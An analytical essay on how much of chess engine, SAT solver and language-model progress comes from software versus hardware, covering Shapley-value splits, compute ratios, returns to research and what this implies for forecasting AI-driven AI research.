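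Grace suggests a common shortcut, subtracting an estimate for hardware from overall progress. The remainder depends on which engine the estimate comes from. In the invented table, subtracting the old engine's 400 leaves 700 for software, and subtracting the new engine's 600 leaves 500.

Her evidence for chess was also thin, and she called the hardware estimates "very noisy". The average program gained 120 Elo when SSDF changed machines in 2008. She used CCRL ratings to estimate that the two doublings of cores added 30 to 60 Elo each and the new 64-bit operating system about 30. That left at most 30 Elo for doubling the clock speed, while forum members usually quoted 60. She put total progress at about 50 Elo a year. If hardware speed doubled every two years, it would have accounted for 30 of those 50 Elo at the forum's figure and at most 15 at hers, and "about half" lies between the two.

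Grace had good reason to reject the extreme view that hardware accounted for all the progress. David Levy and Monroe Newborn had matched each ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989 to a gain of 200 Elo by the best programs, which would leave nothing for software in those 11 years. Grace found that implausible, since Rybka had improved by about 200 Elo between versions 1.1 and 4.1 on equal hardware. An even split had some support on the forums. In *Strength improvements due to software rather than hardware*, Constance asked for evidence because his AI lecturer credited hardware with most of the progress. One reply called the gains "fairly evenly divided", with programming slightly ahead.

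Adamczewski's two-to-one ratio matches Hyatt's, but it is hard to say how much the agreement means because Erdil and Besiroglu don't mention which clock speed Adamczewski fixed or whether he allowed for the interaction. In the invented table, fixing the speed at the old machine's level instead of the new one's would lower the software gain from 700 to 500.

Averaging each cause's contribution over all possible orders avoids having to choose one. In game theory, this average is called the Shapley value. In the invented table, software gets (500 + 700) / 2 = 600 Elo and hardware gets (600 + 400) / 2 = 500, which add up to the full 1,100.

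Erdil and Besiroglu used this method for image classifiers, with three causes (algorithms, compute and training data) and therefore six orders. Nobody had built most of the combinations they needed, such as a 2012 algorithm with a recent compute budget, so they predicted those results from a fitted model. They attributed 65% of the progress from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 to algorithms and 35% to compute. From AlexNet to the much larger ViT-e, the shares were 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data.

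The averaging is fair in the sense that no cause benefits from its place in the sequence. But it gives each side half of the interaction by rule and doesn't show where the interaction came from. It also needs all four ratings, which none of the chess comparisons by Hyatt, Don or Hippke has.

### Interaction is not adaptation

Adaptation is a rise in the compute ratio R. The interaction shows how much better the new software does on the new machine, but it is an unreliable measure of adaptation because it can move in the opposite direction from R.

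Suppose a new engine needs only an eighth of the computation to do exactly what the old one does, on any machine. R is then 8 at every level of play, so there is no adaptation. Suppose also that the new machine is eight times as fast as the old one, and that successive doublings of compute add 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 Elo. The first three doublings add 270 Elo and the next three add 180.

| | Old hardware | Hardware 8 times as fast |
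|---|---|---|
| Old software | 2400 | 2670 |
| New software | 2670 | 2850 |

The interaction is now 180 − 270 = −90 Elo, and it is negative only because returns diminish. Suppose that the new engine is also adapted to the new machine and needs a sixteenth of the old engine's computation there instead of an eighth. If a seventh doubling adds 40 Elo, the new engine's rating on the new machine is 2890. R has doubled, but the interaction is still negative, at −50 Elo.

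The Stockfish project's tests of versions 14 and 17 showed a similar pattern. With one set of openings, version 17's lead was practically the same in fast and slower games, so there was almost no interaction between software and thinking time. Yet the time odds that version 14 needed for an even score more than doubled from the fast games to the slower ones.

When returns diminish, a positive interaction implies a growing compute ratio, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. Suppose the new machine in the first invented table is 100 times as fast as the old one. The old engine gains 400 Elo from that speedup. To climb another 600, from 2900 to 3500, it needs at least 100^(600/400) = 1,000 times as much compute if returns diminish. The new engine makes the same climb with 100 times as much, so R must be at least ten times as high at 3500 as at 2900.

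The eightfold example also shows that Elo shares depend on the order of the changes. The hardware and the software each multiply effective compute by eight, but whichever we change first gets 270 of the 450 Elo, or 60%. Each contributes three doublings of compute in either order, so doublings are the better unit when R is constant. If R varies, the number of software doublings depends on the level of play at which we measure it.

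### Hippke's total

Hippke's estimate has a simpler problem, which is that it depends on which published gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is used. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he divided the 189 Elo that Stockfish 3 gained from eight times the compute by a gap of 379 Elo to get 50%, and by a gap of 631 Elo to get 30%.

Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they contain no hardware progress. His percentages show how much of Stockfish 13's lead an owner of Stockfish 3 could have made up by buying a new computer. To find hardware's share of all the progress, we have to add the two gains together:

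189 / (189 + 379) = 33%

189 / (189 + 631) = 23%

Software's share is then between 67 and 77%, instead of the 50 to 70% that Hippke reported. These figures assume that the hardware changes first. If the software changed first, hardware's contribution would be Stockfish 13's gain from the faster processor. Hippke didn't measure that gain, but it is probably less than 189 Elo because Stockfish 13 starts from a higher level.

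The rating gaps also come from longer games than his. His own matches allow a more consistent calculation. In them, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute to score evenly with Stockfish 13, so software contributed five doublings. Hardware contributed three, which makes its share 3/8, or 38%.

Several other results can be expressed in the same unit:

| Comparison | Hardware doublings | Software doublings | Software's share |
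|---|---|---|---|
| Hyatt, Crafty, 1995–2010 | 10 | 4.5 | 31% |
| Don, Crafty to Rybka 4, 1995–2010 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 52% |
| Christiano, Fritz (1995) to Stockfish 8 (2016) | More than 10 | 5.6 | Less than 36% |
| Zhukov, Fruit (2005) to Stockfish (2020), one core | Less than 3.3 | More than 10.1 | More than 75% |
| Hippke, Stockfish 3 (2013) to Stockfish 13 (2021) | 3 | 5 | 63% |

The software figures in the first two rows are Elo gains divided by 80 and by 60, and the others come from compute ratios. For Fruit, the hardware figure comes from de Man's guess that single-core speed rose less than tenfold. Using all 16 cores of a modern desktop could add as many as four more hardware doublings, which would put the lower bound for software at about 58%.

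Hardware's share of the improvement is largest in the comparisons that start in 1995, and software's is largest in those that start later. This is partly because processors improved more slowly after the mid-2000s. The table can't show that software progress sped up, because the software gains were measured at very different compute budgets.

### A regression with no term for time

Thompson and colleagues took a different approach. They collected ratings and search speeds for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, using games against humans up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that. For 31 programs they fitted this line:

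Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

A tenfold increase in speed is associated with 242 more Elo, or 73 per doubling. The programs lie close to the fitted line, with an R² (a standard measure of fit, unrelated to the compute ratio) of 0.88. The paper describes this result as computing power explaining 88% of the variation in performance, leaving 12% for everything else, including algorithmic improvement that didn't depend on computing power.

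But the model has no term for the year. Software also improved between 1957 and 2019, and programs that searched faster were usually later ones with better algorithms, so the line can't separate the effects of speed and software. By the paper's estimates, search speed grew by 0.14 powers of ten a year, so the formula attributes 242 × 0.14 = 34 Elo a year to compute, out of a total rise of 37.6 Elo a year.

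Suppose instead that compute adds only 121 Elo per tenfold increase, or 17 a year, and that better software adds another 17 a year. If speed had grown at a steady rate, the ratings would fall on the same line, and the regression would still give 242 Elo per tenfold increase even though software was responsible for half of the progress. Speeds actually varied somewhat around the trend, so including the year in the regression could have partly separated the two causes, though not precisely with 31 programs.

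Hippke's experiment on older hardware shows how much the line leaves out. At the time control he used, Stockfish 8 reaches 2850 Elo with about 3,700 nodes a second. The line's formula predicts about 1940 at that speed. Differences in rating scale and time control could explain some of the 900-point gap, but surely not most of it. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite the experiment in their history of computer chess, saying that a modern program on a 1994 PC would have matched Kasparov.

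They knew that two rising trends can appear related when they aren't, so an appendix repeats the analysis using changes from one observation to the next. For chess, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in speed falls from 242 Elo to 93, with a standard error of 55, and R² falls from 0.88 to 0.03. They say this test is demanding because programmers may need time to make full use of new hardware. That is a reasonable defence, but it implies that part of the 242 Elo comes from software. The appendix result is also too noisy to replace the original figure, because its typical error is 1,767 Elo, almost as large as the total rise on SSDF's list between 1984 and 2020.

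Their main argument for a causal reading is that engineers have shown by experiment that more computing improves results, and that organisations have spent heavily on computers for this reason. Self-play experiments with chess engines confirm that more compute helps, but a historical trend can still be much steeper than the effect of compute on a fixed program.

In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This groups Christiano's second and third sources, bigger computers and adaptation, together. Hyatt counted every change in Crafty as software, including any that helped only on faster machines. Part of the gap between 88% and two-thirds therefore comes from different definitions, though the missing term for time would inflate the 88% under either one.

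### The level of play

The split also depends on the level of play the programs must reach. In Christiano's comparison of Fritz with Stockfish 8, hardware was several times more important than software at the 1995 level. At the 2015 level, he thought software mattered far more, because old programs couldn't reach it on any realistic machine.

In the forum discussion that followed in December 2021, a reader offered a toy model to explain this:

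Elo = log(log C) + t, with C = e^t

Here C is compute, *t* is time, and the logarithms are natural. The first term is the contribution of hardware, with strongly diminishing returns, and the second is the contribution of software, which grows at a constant rate. Compute grows exponentially, so log C = *t* and the rating is log *t* + *t*. Its rate of increase is

dElo/dt = 1/t + 1

At *t* = 0.5, hardware adds 2 units of rating per unit of time and software adds 1. At *t* = 1 they add the same amount, and by *t* = 10 hardware adds a tenth as much as software. Two people who measured progress at different times could reach opposite conclusions about which mattered more, and both would be right. The reader ignored all constants and chose the formula by eye, so *t* = 1 doesn't correspond to any particular year.

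In the model, the compute ratio R between software from *t* = 1 and software from *t* = 3 can also depend strongly on the target rating. To reach the old rating of 1, the old program needs 2.72 units of compute and the new one needs 1.14, so R is 2.4. With 20 units, the new program reaches a rating of log 3 + 3 = 4.1. For the old program to match that, log(log C) must equal 3.1, which makes C about 4.2 billion and R about 210 million.

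Adaptation in this example is a factor of almost 90 million, yet the interaction between hardware and software is exactly zero because the model adds a hardware term to a software term. A complete two-by-two table of ratings would give the same split whichever is changed first, and it would not show that the old program was hopeless at the new level.

Erdil and Besiroglu found the same sensitivity with image classifiers. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a classifier to 60% accuracy every 7.7 months, and to 88% accuracy every 0.67 months, more than a tenfold difference in the apparent pace of progress. Early programs could reach an easy target with a moderate increase in compute, but might need almost unlimited amounts to reach a hard one.

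For chess, the toy model probably understates how quickly hardware's contribution falls. Under the double logarithm, the gain from a doubling would drop by about half between 2,000 and 4 million nodes a move. In Laskos's matches, Houdini 3's gain dropped by almost three-quarters over that range, from 303 Elo to 78.

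## What the chess evidence says about software progress in AI

Christiano asked about chess to help forecast what happens when AI systems do most AI research. They might multiply the effort going into software within months, while chip factories and data centres take years to build. Most of the extra research would then have to improve performance on existing computers. Software improvements that work on those computers would have their full effect, but gains that appear only on bigger machines would have to wait until those machines were built.

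Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a condition for this scenario in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability level. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up further improvements by more than 1%, with human labour and compute held fixed. In their tentative calibration, meeting this condition requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been rising.

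Chess can show how much software improves with effort and how much of that improvement needs bigger machines, but not how much AI helps researchers, because Stockfish doesn't write its own patches even as it gets stronger.

Christiano had this scenario in mind when he estimated that 20 years of later chess software would have let a project match the 1995 leader with a fiftieth of the compute. That saving amounts to one doubling every three and a half years, which is slow compared with hardware. But the project could have used as much compute as the leader. On Hippke's ladder, 50 times more compute adds almost 600 Elo to Stockfish 8, enough to score about 97% against the leader. Self-play may exaggerate the gap, but a modest saving in compute could still have given the project an overwhelming advantage in games.

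Christiano reached the opposite answer when the target was 2015 performance. But the 1995 comparison is more relevant to research on fixed hardware, because 2015 performance required both 2015 computers and 2015 programs. Even the factor of 50 may overstate the progress that researchers confined to 1995 machines could have made, since later programmers found many of the improvements by testing on faster machines.

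### Is chess typical?

A reader of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* doubted that chess would reveal much about AI. The reader argued that an unusually long record implies unusually slow progress, and that choosing chess for its consistent ratings excludes fields transformed by a single breakthrough. According to the reader, one paper had cut the computation needed for some problems by 20 orders of magnitude, while for other problems nearly all the gains came from hardware. Measuring progress in chess would help us understand AI only if someone first argued that AI lies near chess on this spectrum.

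Christiano agreed that board games are a selected sample, because they offer an obvious simple approach and so progress starts early. But he knew of very few enormous breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about. He said breakthroughs that large generally came before the problem mattered. He thought the main advantage of chess was its clean data, since the measure of performance has stayed the same, while image classification has moved on to harder tasks. He was also willing to offer similar prizes for work on factoring numbers and testing whether they are prime.

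Selection can also bias estimates towards fast progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, note that Grace advised treating her estimates for six fields as optimistic, partly because people notice the problems that improve quickly. Their example is mixed-integer programming, optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a total speedup of nearly 700,000 times, compared with about 1,500 times from hardware over the same period. The head of a company that sells such solvers designed the benchmark and did the analysis.

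The sceptical reader also described chess progress as an accumulation of narrow tricks, such as faster board representations and endgame tables. Christiano answered that machine learning is "a slow accumulation of little tricks" too. That was a guess, and later experiments on language models, described below, cast some doubt on it.

Another reader thought neural networks had made the old comparison obsolete, because the strongest Go and chess engines owe their advantage to networks that new hardware made practical, while their search methods come from much older literature. Christiano replied that this would matter if research on neural networks followed different rules from research on other software, and he had seen no evidence that it did. If doubling the research effort doubled performance in several fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks, but he would distrust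 a forecast that relied on such returns if they were rare. Matches between old and new engines can't test whether neural network research has similar returns, because they don't measure how much research went into each program.

### Returns to research on Stockfish

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did try to measure it, using Stockfish's development from 2013 to 2024. They fitted a standard equation from the economics of growth, in which *A* is the program's efficiency and *I* is research effort:

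growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the program gets better. The returns to research are *r* = λ/β. If effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows *r* times as fast as effort.

To see why forecasters care whether *r* is above 1, suppose the software does the research, so that effort *I* rises in proportion to efficiency *A*. Replacing *I* with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. This is a simple case of the condition Cunningham and colleagues use.

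For research effort, Erdil and colleagues counted the tests completed each day on Fishtest. For efficiency, they converted Stockfish's Elo gains with a formula recommended by a major contributor to the project:

*A* = exp(Elo gain / 143)

Efficiency doubles with every 99 Elo (143 × ln 2). Estimates of 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β give *r* = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the estimate is below 1 by little more than one standard error. Dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of testing (23% a year) would have given 2.4, because this method assumes that both have already settled into steady growth.

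The evidence that testing affects progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but including the number of tests in a model fitted to the first 80% of the data only slightly improved its predictions for the rest. Progress may also lead to more testing, since people may put more effort into a project when it looks promising. NNUE caused the largest jump in the series when it arrived in 2020, but a count of Fishtest tests leaves out the earlier work on such networks in shogi.

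Fishtest tests are also an awkward measure for the scenario with fixed hardware. Each test uses computer time, so a hundred times as many programmers couldn't run a hundred times as many tests on the same machines. Ideas and computing for experiments increased together in the period the estimate covers, so it doesn't show what extra ideas alone would have achieved.

The conversion from Elo is a bigger problem. It counts every 99 Elo as a doubling of compute at any level of play, so the same Elo gain always gives the same compute ratio. This assumes that the software has not adapted to bigger hardware. Stockfish 17's lead of about 165 Elo over Stockfish 14 converts to a ratio of 3.2 in both fast and slower games, but the project's own time-odds tests put the ratio at about 6 in the fast games and 16 in the slower ones. Between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, the formula gives too high a ratio.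 It converts the project's figure of 631 Elo to about 80, while Hippke measured 32.

These errors matter because *r* depends directly on the conversion. If a doubling is worth half as much Elo, the same rating history represents twice as many doublings, which halves β in the equation and doubles *r*. In general, if a doubling is worth *x* Elo, then

*r* ≈ 0.825 × 99 / *x*

and *r* exceeds 1 when *x* is below 82. The time odds between versions 14 and 17 imply about 64 Elo per doubling in fast games and 41 in slower ones. Applied to the whole history, those values would put *r* at about 1.3 and 2. Hippke's ratio for versions 3 and 13 implies 126 Elo per doubling, which would put it at about 0.65. So the Stockfish data don't settle whether the returns are above or below the threshold.

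### Old and new SAT solvers

One reader pointed Christiano to an experiment similar in design to his own, but with SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds true or false values for its variables that make the formula true, or proves that no such values exist. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old solvers and three recent ones on two computers, a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a 2.6 GHz Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas each solver solved.

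| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege, 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose, 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal, 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19, 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 formulas on the old computer, and the old solvers solved an average of 80 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues call this a slight advantage for software. The advantage doesn't hold for every pair of solvers, since siege, an old solver, did better on the new computer than MapleSat19, a new solver, did on the old one.

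Unlike the chess comparisons, the study covers all four combinations of old and new software and hardware. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 formulas, and new solvers on the new computer solved 191. Switching to the new computer added 27 formulas for the old solvers and 97 for the new ones. About half of the total gain of 138 appeared only when both software and hardware changed. Averaging software's contribution over the two orders in which the changes could be made (the Shapley method) gives software 55% of the total gain.

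Individual solvers differ as much as chess engines do in how much they gain from newer hardware. Grasp solved only three more formulas on a computer 20 years newer. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the weakest of the three recent solvers on the old one so, as in chess, which modern program is best depends on the machine.

These counts don't give a compute ratio because every solver had the same time limit. The choice of formulas may also have helped the newer programs, since the formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012 and programmers have often used them to tune solvers. Fichte and colleagues left out some of the more recent competition formulas because they were too large for the old computer, and they warn that other formulas or solvers might give a different result.

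Erdil and colleagues nevertheless used the study to estimate returns to research on SAT solvers. Because it concluded that software mattered at least as much as hardware, and they took hardware to double every two years, they assumed that solvers had also doubled in efficiency every two years. They measured effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject, and their median estimate of *r* was 3.5, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 6.9. The same method gave 1.4 for computer vision and 1.1 for linear programming, again with wide ranges. Chess has the lowest estimate, which might support the reader who called it unrepresentative, but that estimate used a different measure of effort. The doubling time for SAT solvers also rests on weak evidence, since the study found only a small difference in the number of formulas solved.

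### Training language models

The chess and SAT experiments vary the compute a program uses while it plays or solves a problem, whereas research on AI progress has mostly measured training compute, which developers use once to produce a model. Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to match the image classifier AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Because they fixed an old level of performance, their measurement resembles a new-on-old match. It also depends on how efficiently AlexNet was trained. Its developers could have stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90 with almost no loss of accuracy, and the factor would then have been 30.

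Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms for language models had produced a gain of a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which improvements could account for this gain. They trained small models with and without particular changes, such as newer optimisers and ways of encoding word order, and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older type of network, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. In Crafty, null-move pruning and late move reductions also produced a smaller combined gain than their separate gains would predict.

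The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory. Its successor, the Transformer, can compare all the pieces of a passage directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted these curves, with *C* the training compute in arithmetic operations and 1.9 the lowest loss they assumed possible:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

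Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, this ratio rose from 7.9 at a weak level of performance to 29 at a stronger one. This is adaptation in Christiano's sense, with training compute in place of compute per move. But a Transformer without several later refinements had almost the same slope as a modern one, so those refinements help about equally at every size.

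The other change whose value grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others favoured larger models. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper showed that model size and the amount of text should grow together. The two rules gave similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested but diverged at larger ones. Similarly, a chess engine tuned for one search speed can play worse at another.

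Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they made up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. At 10^16 operations, total progress may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of Moore's law. As in Christiano's reading of chess, hardware contributed more at the old scale and software more at the new one. But most of the total comes from two large changes, which fits poorly with his description of machine learning as many little tricks.

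### How secure the language-model result is

The total depends on a long extrapolation. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 pieces of text per parameter. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each piece of text, training took about 2 × 10^17 operations, some 65,000 times less than the 2023 budget. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the results at 10^16 operations. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, roughly twice the current figure.

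The LSTMs may also have performed below their potential. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each type of network, but they found little earlier work on training large LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. Old chess engines may likewise perform below their potential on modern computers.

Even the target of 22,000 is uncertain. According to a correction by Parker Whitfill that Gundlach and colleagues cite, it could be about ten times too high, because larger models also tended to have better algorithms. The regression by Thompson and colleagues had the same problem with chess programs. If Whitfill is right, the target would be about 2,200, which is less than the reconstructed gain of 3,360.

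Better training text may account for much of the progress the experiments missed. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model and measured its loss on text from the same collection, so they couldn't detect gains from choosing better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better text contributed more than better designs, but they call it naive to conclude that most progress from 2019 to 2024 was simply data engineering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that most software progress may have come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may have come from a few scale-dependent changes. It also says that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

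Measured efficiency gains also depend on the choice of reference model. Suppose developers train the same kind of modern Transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The advantage over the LSTM keeps growing without any new invention, just as the compute ratio between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 rose when only the games got longer.

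Christiano's 50 covers compute per move and excludes training, so none of these ratios can be compared directly with it. The closest parallel to a longer chess search is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to such models was worth as much as ten times the original training compute, though each answer takes more compute. Their own study excludes that gain.

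### Research with fixed compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applied the first version of the Gundlach results to the scenario Christiano had in mind. From 2017 to 2025, algorithms appeared to become 21,400 times as efficient as training budgets grew. With the budget held at 10^18 operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months instead of 7. Nearly all of the smaller gain still came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Forethought also argues that scale-dependence may be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues claim. They credited mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a constant twofold gain, but other studies found larger gains that grew with compute.

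These figures suggest that research on fixed hardware would bring slower progress than the historical trend. Forethought points out that they could also support the opposite forecast. If each level of compute makes new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, today's larger computers may already allow improvements that nobody has found, and past progress would be a poor guide to how many there are. Such improvements may be hard to recognise in small experiments. Hyatt similarly said that, in chess, a null-move reduction of 3 would fail on a 60 MHz Pentium. A research effort with many AI workers but little compute for experiments might therefore miss these improvements.

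The same reasoning applies to proposals to control AI development. A limit on the size of training runs would hold back capabilities for longer if most algorithmic gains need larger runs. Trying to slow algorithmic research while training runs kept growing would probably do less, because bigger experiments would make useful ideas easier to spot.

At least one measurement suggests that algorithms can improve quickly even when the performance target stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain that gain, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found far smaller gains from later changes to the Transformer, but their study ends in 2023 and doesn't test better training text.
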